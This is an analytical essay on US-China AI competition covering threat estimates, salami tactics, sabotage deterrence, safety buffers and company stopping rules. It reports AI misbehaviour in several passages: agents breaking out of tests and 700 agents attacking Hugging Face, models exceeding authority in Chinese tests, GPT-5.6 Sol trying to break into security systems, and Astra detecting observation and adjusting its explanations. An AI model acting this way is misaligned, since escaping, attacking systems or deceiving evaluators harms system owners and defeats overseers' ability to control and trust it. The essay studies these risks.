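Neither the Chinese nor the American government has published an estimate of the danger threshold. Their officials have said a good deal about whether they fear losing control of AI, but those statements do not show how capable they think it would have to be for that to happen.

In 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risks. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". B would be expected to react to A in this way. Later that year,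 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which did not require them to agree about where control would fail.

Sullivan thinks the Chinese considered loss of control too abstract to matter for how they were using AI. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks, doubts that they were so unaware of the risks or so uninterested in AGI. He points out that Chinese laboratories follow American AI closely and lack computing power, so Beijing may have presented falling behind as a choice.

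China's public position has changed since then. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi's speech of 17 July 2026, in which he urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In September TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, wrote that AI was showing signs of recursive self-improvement and that its development might go beyond human control. MIRI collected these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample.

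The article that China's security minister, Chen Yixin, published in September is weaker evidence. According to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, the six risks he listed are threats to political security, cyberattacks, espionage, technological monopoly, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. Loss of control is not among them, although the L.A. Times presented the article as a warning about runaway AI. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* finds that Chen saw the dangers mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and rivalry. He did not mention the American companies' calls to slow down.

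China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wanted faster progress on chips and software as well as more monitoring. A government worried mainly about hostile foreigners using AI has a reason to catch up with them, while one worried about losing control of AI has a reason to slow down.

Other Chinese institutions differ in emphasis. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, warned in May that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported cooperation on loss of control in autonomous systems, but said China would not accept risk assessments defined by the United States alone. These experts do not speak for the government.

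### What Washington has said

The Americans warned of runaway AI in Geneva, but their president has since become one of the most prominent sceptics of that danger. The L.A. Times reports that in September 2026 Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 19 November he told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that called for care. He added that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

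Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in AI talks with China, gave a different reason for carrying on. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that this leaves room for a change of policy if China is willing to cooperate. The remark doesn't show where Bessent thinks the threshold lies, because State A, terrified at 0.625 but unwilling to fall behind, would say the same thing as a state that saw no danger.

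The American government is also divided. The L.A. Times reports that Trump's advisers disagree about whether to negotiate with China at all, and that the newest models alarmed parts of the administration enough that they supported a loose federal framework for releasing them. The Center for American Progress says this framework amounts to a secret licensing system. Officials can therefore treat some models as dangerous while the president publicly dismisses the danger.

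The two governments have moved closer on the use of AI in war. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to a Chinese state account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A rule about who approves an attack restricts how armies use AI without limiting how capable it becomes.

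Vague terms make it harder to detect whether rival states place the threshold at different levels. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Used that way, the term covers all AI, so it cannot also mark the level at which AI becomes dangerous. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a brief item from a news aggregator, says that the two leaders discussed superintelligence in November without going into a definition. "Loss of control" is no clearer. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from the research centre CISS at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI.

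### Trusting one's own project

Each government might also place the threshold higher for its own projects than for its rival's. The Center for American Progress suspects that the Chinese leadership believes its own laboratories are under control, and that the leadership's greatest fear is an American company rushing out a model the company cannot control. This is a guess, but such a belief would be reasonable if the threshold depends on safeguards and each side thinks its own are better.

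In the illustrative model, suppose that each project has its own threshold, which its own state places between 0.5 and 1.5 and the rival state places between 0 and 1. Both states again go to 0.625. Each puts the chance of ruin at 12.5 per cent from its own project and 62.5 per cent from its rival's, for a combined chance of about 67 per cent. Both governments would then sincerely warn about loss of control while continuing to build, and each would think that the other was the one that needed to stop.

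The conditions China set out before the September talks are consistent with this. The state broadcaster CCTV said the two sides should first separate genuine security threats from technological competition. It also said the United States should prove that any rules would bind its own companies, and named Anthropic.

### Would evidence bring the estimates together?

An optimist about the race could argue that these differences are temporary, because both governments can read about the same incidents and their estimates should converge as evidence accumulates. The change in China's position since Geneva supports this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the L.A. Times that Beijing was watching incidents such as the Hugging Face attack very closely. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, reported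 that the institute's tests had reproduced some of this behaviour, with leading models exceeding their authority and attacking real systems under certain conditions.

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann also supports convergence. If two rational people start from the same assumptions and each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows, and so on, they must agree. But rival governments do not start from the same assumptions, and neither can be sure that the other is stating its real estimate. Bostrom and colleagues point out that disagreements often persist even after people have shared and discussed all the obvious facts.

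For example, Cotra and Hu both accept that agents broke out of their tests in the 2026 incidents, but they differ on how far AI is from the point where control would fail. Cotra judged the Hugging Face attack to be more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Hu thinks the recent incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control. She notes that some of the tests were run with the safeguards that protect the public switched off, and that everyone is still trying to identify the risk thresholds.

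Evidence can also make the estimates converge on the wrong level. Suppose the two states in the model reach 0.5 and nothing goes wrong. A now knows that the threshold is not below 0.5, so its range shrinks from 0–1 to 0.5–1, and its average estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.75. B never expected trouble below 0.5, so its average stays at 1. The gap between the averages has halved, but only A has changed its estimate. Each safe step leads A to conclude that it was too cautious, whether B was right or both were lucky.

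The race slows only if the more optimistic state lowers its estimate of the threshold. If A adopted B's estimate, both would still go to 0.625, but if B adopted A's, both could stop at 0.25. Safety research that reassures a cautious government therefore does little to change the pace, while research that alarms an optimistic one could slow it a great deal.

The source of the evidence matters too. The most advanced models are American, so China depends on American companies for much of what it knows about their failures, and it has reason to suspect that American warnings are meant to keep it behind. Helen Toner, director of the Georgetown research centre CSET, has said that "a huge way to influence China" is to show honestly what the American side is observing and doing about it. The Center for American Progress proposed opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging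 Face attack. This would address optimism in Beijing but not in the White House, which already has access to the evidence.

A partial failure at a level that the optimist considered safe is the most useful evidence short of a catastrophe. B gave no chance to a threshold below 0.5, so if an AI system briefly escaped its makers at 0.4, B would have to question the assumptions behind its whole range rather than adjust it slightly. The Hugging Face attack may have had this effect on officials who had considered runaway AI an academic question. It did not have this effect on Trump, who used the word "hoax" two months later.

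## Can a series of small capability gains carry states across the threshold?

Two governments could agree on roughly where the danger threshold lies, refuse to approach it in one leap, and still cross it through steps that each looked too small to argue about. Scholars of international conflict call this pattern salami tactics in territorial disputes, where a state makes a large total gain through advances that are each too small to provoke a response.

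### Why rivals give way to small steps

*Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the Texas National Security Review, traces the phrase back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of slicing away his rivals' party like salami. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrates the idea with a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades, then goes a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

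Schelling's explanation is that most commitments are vague at the edges. No state goes to war because a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. If there is no clear line between minor and major trespasses, an intruder can start with one too small to punish and gradually do more, and the defender never faces a sudden challenge that calls for the response it promised.

A defender may give way even when it sees the pattern of small gains. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, models the problem Britain faced in the 1930s, when it was losing power and did not know how much a rising state wanted. If the rising state's aims were limited, concessions would be better than war. If they were unlimited, Britain should fight while it was still strong. Standing firm early therefore risked an unnecessary war, but waiting risked a war Britain would lose. In Powell's equilibrium,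 the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

Concessions can continue even when neither state is uncertain about the other. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models a state that can repeatedly claim more territory from a rival. The rival accepts each claim or goes to war, and each gain improves the first state's odds in any later war. The first state claims just enough to leave its rival barely willing to accept. If each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, Fearon's formula makes each new slice

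c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the rival's cost of war, and δ is the weight it gives the next period relative to this one. If a war costs as much as the whole territory yields in one period, and δ is 0.8, each slice is 4 per cent of the territory. A rival that starts with half the territory loses all of it in 13 periods without a fight. War can break out in Fearon's model if a small gain, such as a foothold across a river, causes a sudden jump in power.

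An AI lead also increases a state's later power, so Fearon's result suggests that a rival might never find a good time to fight if the lead grows steadily, but might if it jumps suddenly.

### Small seizures in practice

The political scientist Dan Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, compares a small seizure to a thief grabbing a wallet and betting that the victim won't attack to get it back. Diplomats call such a seizure a fait accompli. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports that Altman counted 112 land grabs of this kind between 1918 and 2016. Of the 36 island seizures he counted since 1918, only the one in the Falklands led to war. Altman's thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), found that two-thirds of land grabs targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border, that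 the defender's red line did not clearly cover.

The American seizure of Florida shows how small gains accumulate. In the early 1800s Spain held Florida, including river mouths that American farmers used to export their goods. In 1810 President James Madison sent a single agent to tell people in West Florida that the United States would welcome them if they broke with Spain. Rebels took the fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the district a month later. In 1812 another agent, with about 80 men, seized a border town and Amelia Island in East Florida. When Britain protested, Madison disowned the agent but told the governor of Georgia not to make the men give the land back. American troops took Mobile in 1813 without a fight.

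In 1818 General Andrew Jackson entered Florida to fight the Seminoles and captured every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. President James Monroe blamed Jackson for exceeding his orders, while his secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, warned the Spanish negotiator that Spain would soon have no Florida left to give. Spain ceded Florida in 1819.

Spain had reasons to accept each loss. Rebellions were breaking up its American empire, and a war with the United States would probably have destroyed what remained. The European powers had refused military help. American leaders also blamed renegades for the seizures and claimed self-defense. In return for Florida, Spain got a firm border between its Mexican territory and the United States. Six years later Adams, by then president, instructed his envoy to ask newly independent Mexico to move that border.

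This case illustrates salami tactics but does not test how often they work, because *Salami Tactics* chose it for its close fit with the article's model. Schelling notes that such tactics sometimes fail. He thinks the Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba step by step without realising that American patience had a limit. War on the Rocks adds that small seizures cluster around long-running disputes over small islands and thinly populated land, so the figures may be a poor guide to contests over something as valuable as advanced AI.

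The Americans in Florida had to worry only about how Spain and its possible allies would respond, so taking small slices made them safer. In an AI race, small steps can keep a state below the level at which its rival would respond, but together they bring it as close to the danger threshold as one large step of the same total size.

### What ten small steps add up to

Suppose the danger threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 on a scale of capability, and the leading state advances in ten steps of 0.05. The first step carries a 5 per cent risk. If nothing goes wrong, the threshold must lie in the remaining 0.95, so the next step carries a slightly higher risk, 0.05 / 0.95. The tenth carries the highest risk, 0.05 / 0.55, or 9.1 per cent. The chance of crossing the threshold at some point in the ten steps is still 50 per cent, the same as for a single leap to 0.5.

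The result depends on what the state believed at the start.

| Belief about the threshold | Riskiest single step | Total risk of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 1 | 9.1% | 50% |
| Equally likely anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | 33% | 50% |
| 50% chance that it lies below 0.1, otherwise anywhere from 0.1 to 1 | 33% | 72% |
| 50% chance that there is none, otherwise anywhere from 0 to 1 | 3.2% | 25% |
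| Every step carries the same 5% risk | 5% | 40% |

The danger of small steps is hardest to see when the threshold could lie almost anywhere. In the second row, a government would have a clear reason to stop, because the first eight steps are safe and the last two are obviously dangerous, whereas in the first and fourth rows no step stands out as dangerous.

Limiting the risk of each step does not solve this problem. Suppose a government approves any advance with a risk below 10 per cent, and believes the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If developers propose steps of 0.1, it rejects the first because its risk is exactly 10 per cent. If they propose steps of 0.05, it approves ten and stops at 0.5. If they propose steps of 0.01, it approves 90 and stops at 0.9, having accepted a 90 per cent chance of disaster in total. The same rule therefore allows more total risk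 when releases are smaller and more frequent.

### How survival misleads

A government that has taken many safe steps may judge the next one by that record. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if every attempt carries the same risk and nothing is known about that risk in advance, the chance that the next attempt fails after n safe ones is 1 / (n + 2). The table compares this estimate with the actual risk of each step of size 0.05 when the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

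| Step | Actual risk | Risk estimated from the safety record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 17% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 15 | 17% | 6.3% |
| 19 | 50% | 5% |

The two estimates agree at the tenth step, then diverge. By the nineteenth, the government thinks a step is ten times safer than it is. Laplace's rule suits repeated trials of the same thing, such as flights of one type of aircraft. It fails here because each step takes the state to a level that nobody has tried.

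A safe record can be evidence that no threshold exists. In the fourth row of the earlier table, ten safe steps lower the chance that one exists from 50 to 33 per cent. But the risk of the next step rises from 2.5 per cent at the start to 3.3 per cent, because a threshold, if there is one, must now lie in a smaller range. A government could therefore be right to become more optimistic about AI in general even as each new release became more dangerous.

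The record of past decisions is also selective, because if crossing the threshold ruins everyone, any government still able to review that record will find that no earlier step crossed it.

### What restarts the advance

None of this explains why a state would keep advancing. In Diekert's model of a shared resource, users push forward once or not at all, because surviving one step gives them no reason to take another. This is a strong objection to the idea that rivals would drift across the threshold, but only if nothing else changes.

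In the illustrative model, g is the direct benefit of more capable AI and w is the value of being ahead. Two states with g = 0.5 and w = 1 go to 0.25 and stop. Each row of this invented sequence keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| What changes | Where both states stop next | Risk of this advance | Total risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| AI becomes more useful (g rises to 1) | 0.33 | 11% | 33% |
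| New leaders value a lead more (w rises to 1.5) | 0.43 | 14% | 43% |
| A new rival makes a lead worth more (w rises to 2) | 0.50 | 13% | 50% |
| Scientists raise the top of the range from 1 to 1.25 | 0.69 | 38% | 69% |

The risk in the last row is based on the original range. Under the scientists' revised range, the final advance would carry a risk of only 25 per cent.

At each point, the states act consistently with what they want and believe at the time. Under the original values, both would have been worse off going to 0.5 than stopping at 0.25, so neither had any reason to propose it. They reach 0.5 because each pause lasts only until the next change, and all four changes could easily occur over several years of an AI race. Even a government that foresaw these changes could not bind its successors or prevent a new rival from entering the race.

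### How smoothly does AI advance?

Salami tactics matter less if AI advances in large jumps, because each jump would be conspicuous. The IAPS article on deterrence describes progress so far as fairly steady and says that a jump would be surprising. The August 2025 critique in AI Frontiers argues that progress towards superintelligence will come in rapid spurts. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than its American competitors. DeepSeek gave better algorithms as one reason. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said they were surprised.

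These two descriptions may be compatible. A company sees its models improve week by week, while its rivals see only what it releases. If a developer advances in steps of 0.05 but reveals only every fifth one, outsiders see jumps of 0.25. DeepSeek's progress may have looked much smoother from inside the company than it did to outsiders.

Published measurements can also leave the path unclear. Anthropic reported that the share of its research done by AI systems with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months. If the share grew by five percentage points each month, it would reach 31 per cent the next month at that rate. If it grew by a constant percentage, it nearly doubled each month and would next reach about 50 per cent. A rival that knew only the two published figures could not tell which to expect.

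Some changes have been abrupt. Models suddenly got better at adding large numbers, and within months we went from lone cheating agents to the 700 that attacked Hugging Face. Neither example shows that underlying capability jumped. The models' arithmetic improved because people prompted them differently, and the attack was the work of many agents together. But control depends on what systems do, so a small improvement in capability could still make them much more dangerous.

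### Why no single step justifies sabotage

Deterrence by sabotage, as proposed in MAIM, requires a rival to decide that a particular project has gone too far. Salami tactics make that decision hard even for a government that fully understands the danger.

In the illustrative model, when state B was more optimistic than state A about where the threshold lay, A would have accepted up to a 42 per cent chance of a ruinous war to stop B from taking both states from 0.25 to 0.625. If B instead advances by 0.05 at a time and A judges each step on its own, A should accept only a 4.6 per cent chance of war to prevent the step from 0.25 to 0.30, and at most 9.4 per cent for any step up to 0.60. If sabotage carried a 10 per cent chance of war, A would therefore have good reason to stop the whole advance but would let every step pass.

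A far-sighted state A would treat B's first step as the start of the whole advance, but like the declining state in Powell's model, it would have to be confident that B meant to keep going.

Naming a trigger in advance would be difficult because, according to the IAPS article, there is no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Even recursive self-improvement, the usual candidate for a trigger, is a matter of degree. The United States could keep adding computing power and enlarging its training runs without ever giving China a clear reason to act.

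A precise trigger suggests that everything short of it is acceptable. Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticised American policy on Iran on these grounds, arguing that by singling out the enrichment of uranium above 90 per cent, Washington gave the impression that it would tolerate other work on nuclear weapons, such as designing and testing warheads. A rule that allowed sabotage only after AI research became fully automated might likewise seem to permit automating 95 per cent of it.

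Officials within a government can also disagree about whether a rival has crossed a line. *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016) describes how American policymakers late in the Cold War could not agree on a standard for judging Soviet deployments. Doves were reassured by the bombers and submarines that would survive an attack, while hawks insisted that the United States had to seek a nuclear advantage.

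### Seeing the rival's project

Small steps are also harder to detect. Suppose A's estimates of B's capability can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. Two estimates could then differ by 0.2 even if B had not advanced, so A can be certain that B has moved only if they differ by more than that. If B advances in steps of 0.05, unlucky errors could keep the estimates within 0.2 of each other for eight steps, and A might not be certain until the ninth. If B started from 0 and the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, those nine steps would already have carried a 45 per cent risk of crossing it.

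The critique in AI Frontiers identifies four obstacles to observing a rival's AI:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are easier to watch than new algorithms, so they may be poor guides to progress.
- A breakthrough could arrive faster than spies could report it.
- Development spread across many laboratories is hard to track.
- Spying can itself raise tensions, partly because a state watching for danger could use the same access to steal its rival's technology.

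A state could miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. For example, American officials might think China was stockpiling chips to build superintelligence when the chips were meant for a national cloud-computing service.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one suspicious project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and spies raise the alarm for 90 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of harmless projects. Then only about a third of the alarms would be real. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever harmless projects are far more common than dangerous ones.

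Nuclear weapons were easier to observe than AI capabilities. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive particles from the air, but some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects no such physical evidence when the first superintelligence appears, and thinks people may recognise it only gradually.

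### The case for sabotage without a clear line

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang addressed part of this problem in their original proposal, as AI Frontiers' critique acknowledges. They wanted states to develop ways of telling destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacked a data centre that only served consumers. They considered cyber-espionage against a rival's project relatively easy, and expected AI-assisted verification to help once development needed fewer computers. According to the critique, however, the verification tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

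The IAPS article gives further arguments that sabotage could deter without a clear line. NATO has never defined exactly what a Russian drone must do before a member state shoots it down, yet the possibility still restrains Russia. Schelling similarly argued that a state facing salami tactics can make small trespasses less inviting by occasionally reacting when it doesn't have to, much as a few randomly placed booby traps can partly substitute for a reliable tripwire. Sabotage also varies in severity, so China could start with a minor cyberattack to show the United States where the limit lies.

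These arguments work better against a deliberate advance than against drift. A government that knows it is testing its rival's tolerance can take a cyberattack as a warning, but one that believes it is only keeping its companies competitive may see the same attack as aggression. Each act of unpredictable sabotage also risks war, and the NATO comparison involves a single aircraft rather than a country's most valuable industry.

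Altman favours tripwires, such as the Western troops stationed in West Berlin during the Cold War, because a clear declaration alone often fails to deter a small seizure of territory. He warns that placing a tripwire can provoke the other side. The closest equivalent for AI would be foreign inspectors inside data centres, whom a state would have to admit voluntarily.

The IAPS article estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, about a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25 per cent chance that deterrence by sabotage would work as its advocates describe. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and he treats the three steps as largely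 independent.

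## How large a safety buffer is needed, and do stopping rules hold?

A developer that might drift across the danger threshold in small steps can decide in advance where to stop. It needs a safety buffer, which is a margin between its stopping point and the estimated threshold, and a stopping rule, which commits it to halt or slow down if it observes something specified beforehand. Leading AI companies have published such rules since 2023. In 2026, OpenAI gave one of its models the highest rating under its rules for the first time.

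### What a buffer has to cover

A safety buffer has to cover all the growth in an AI system's capabilities that can happen before a halt takes effect, plus the error in measuring them. The developer keeps improving the system between tests, and for some time after a bad result while people check the finding and shut work down. The test may also miss some of what the system can do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the danger threshold is estimated at 100 and capability doubles every four months. The developer tests every three months and needs one month to halt, so a system that scores just below the stopping point can keep growing for four months after the test. The test may also show only half of a system's true capability. A system that scores just under 25 may then really be at nearly 50, and it will be at nearly 100 by the time the developer can stop. The developer must therefore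 stop at a score of 25, a quarter of the estimated danger threshold.

The general rule is

stopping score = T / (m × 2^(L/d))

where T is the danger threshold, m is the largest factor by which true capability may exceed the score, L is the lag before an effective halt, and d is the time in which capability doubles.

| Capability doubles every | Lag before a halt | Share of true capability a test may show | Stop at this share of the danger level |
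|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | Half | 25% |
| 4 months | 1 month | Half | 42% |
| 4 months | 4 months | All | 50% |
| 4 months | 4 months | A quarter | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 4 months | Half | 40% |
| 2 months | 4 months | Half | 12.5% |

The last row matters most for AI, because recursive self-improvement could shorten the doubling time just as a developer neared the threshold. A developer that chose to stop at 25 based on past growth could then reach 200, twice the danger level, by the time its halt took effect.

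The calculation also assumes that the threshold T is known. If the estimate of T could be double the true value, the stopping score halves again, to 12.5. If the threshold could lie almost anywhere, a buffer lowers the risk but cannot remove it. If a system hides its abilities from its testers, nobody can reliably estimate m.

### What a rival's lead changes

A developer that keeps a buffer by stopping at a quarter of the danger level gives up two doublings, or eight months of progress in this example, and a rival may carry on.

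If the leader halts at 50 while a rival four months behind, at 25, continues, the rival catches up after four months and reaches 100 after eight. The leader would have reached 100 in four months, so its halt delays the first crossing of 100 by four months, the length of its lead. Stopping at 25 would also have caused a four-month delay. A larger buffer protects the leader against its own mistakes, but it gives the world no extra time unless the rival stops too.

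The size of a developer's lead affects how much safety margin it is likely to keep. With a year's lead, it could spend a year improving its safeguards and still be level with its rival when it resumed. With a month's lead, it would fall behind before it had achieved much, so it is tempted to reduce the margin even though it could still cross the threshold by mistake. A developer that is already behind cannot postpone the first crossing of the threshold by pausing.

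American companies may have only a short lead. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that the leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many open-weight models come from China. On that estimate, if every leading American company halted, open-weight models would catch up in about four months. It could take longer if their developers depend on copying American models, because they would then slow down as well.

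### How the first frameworks set their margins

Anthropic (2023) set a numerical safety buffer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model would reach level 3 (ASL-3) if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself, defined as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's capabilities outran the safeguards for its level.

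Anthropic measured how far a model was from each level of concern in effective compute, roughly the computing power the model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the level of concern.

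The buffer was big enough for growth between tests but left little room for error. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could be two-thirds of the way to the level of concern by the next test. The remaining factor of 1.5 had to cover both measurement error and any training that continued during the evaluation. If the tests had understated the model by half, it could have been a third beyond the level of concern when the warning came.

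A sixfold buffer in effective compute also covers less time as progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a ninefold yearly gain in effective compute as an example of ordinary progress and an 81-fold gain as double that pace. A sixfold gain takes about ten months at the first rate and about five at the second. Tests tied to effective compute at least become more frequent when progress accelerates, unlike tests on a fixed calendar.

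Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training and investigate after a warning if the safeguards were not ready. It could write new tests and continue if it found the old ones too strict. If a model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. The policy allowed a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. But it did not let Anthropic treat a model as safe merely because rivals' models were equally dangerous, on the grounds that this would start a race to the bottom.

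OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. It barred the company from releasing a model that it still rated High after safeguards, and from further developing one that it still rated Critical. The revised framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm to be in place before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, follows the logic of the buffer calculation more closely. Its tests have alert thresholds, which are meant to give a warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

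These levels mark abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or finding security flaws, that could do severe harm without better safeguards. They are not the danger threshold itself, because a company can cross one without losing control of its model. The rules let the company continue once it judges its safeguards good enough.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in October 2024, explaining in the policy's change log that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. Instead, it required staff to make the case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It also lengthened the test interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to improve the tests.

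If testing is immature, the margin should be wider. Canada's cod scientists made a comparable mistake when they gave up their margin because of an estimate that later proved too high. Still, people may take false comfort from a number that nobody can justify, and Anthropic did keep a general duty to stay clear of its thresholds. However, outsiders could check a sixfold buffer more easily than whether a model is "sufficiently far" from danger.

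The 2024 revision also turned the self-copying trigger into a "checkpoint" that called for more testing rather than stronger protections. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger while still learning about the threats, and no longer thought this level of ability called for ASL-3 safeguards. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, preferred Anthropic's older promise to stop supplying a model already on sale to new customers if it found that it had underestimated the model and that the model could pass the danger tests. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed interim measures if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately.

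On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said the new policy drew on more than two years' experience with the old one's benefits and shortcomings. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's argument is close to the calculation about a rival's lead. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it commits to delaying development in two situations:

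- Anthropic has a significant lead in developing a model that could automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts only while the lead does.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until it matched their precautions.

In a close race, Anthropic would have no significant lead and might be unable to tell how careful its rivals were, so neither commitment would apply. In other cases, Anthropic's policy is only to "strongly consider" pausing. This roughly matches Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm with a clear lead waits for safety to catch up but tied firms may race.

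Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no laboratory's promises can be trusted. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that California, New York and the European Union drew on company frameworks when they wrote their own rules, so the policy change may matter beyond Anthropic.

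Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a stopping rule, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July 2026 version, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at twice its expected pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Steady overall progress does not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools, because Anthropic thinks a steady trend is likely to continue rather than accelerate. But the factors that hold progress back might ease, and a developer waiting for the overall pace to double would then see the effect of automation late.

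### When OpenAI reached its Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

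OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test measures. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built another version from 20 newer flaws. While taking that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

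OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cybersecurity abilities. In tests that tried to trick models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company relied on other filters to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse.

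OpenAI also tested the two models for the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. It gave them extremely hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to break in in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is reassuring only if it did not detect it was being tested. Tom's Hardware reports that in tests of its ability to evade oversight, Astra began to detect when it was being watched and adjusted its explanations accordingly.

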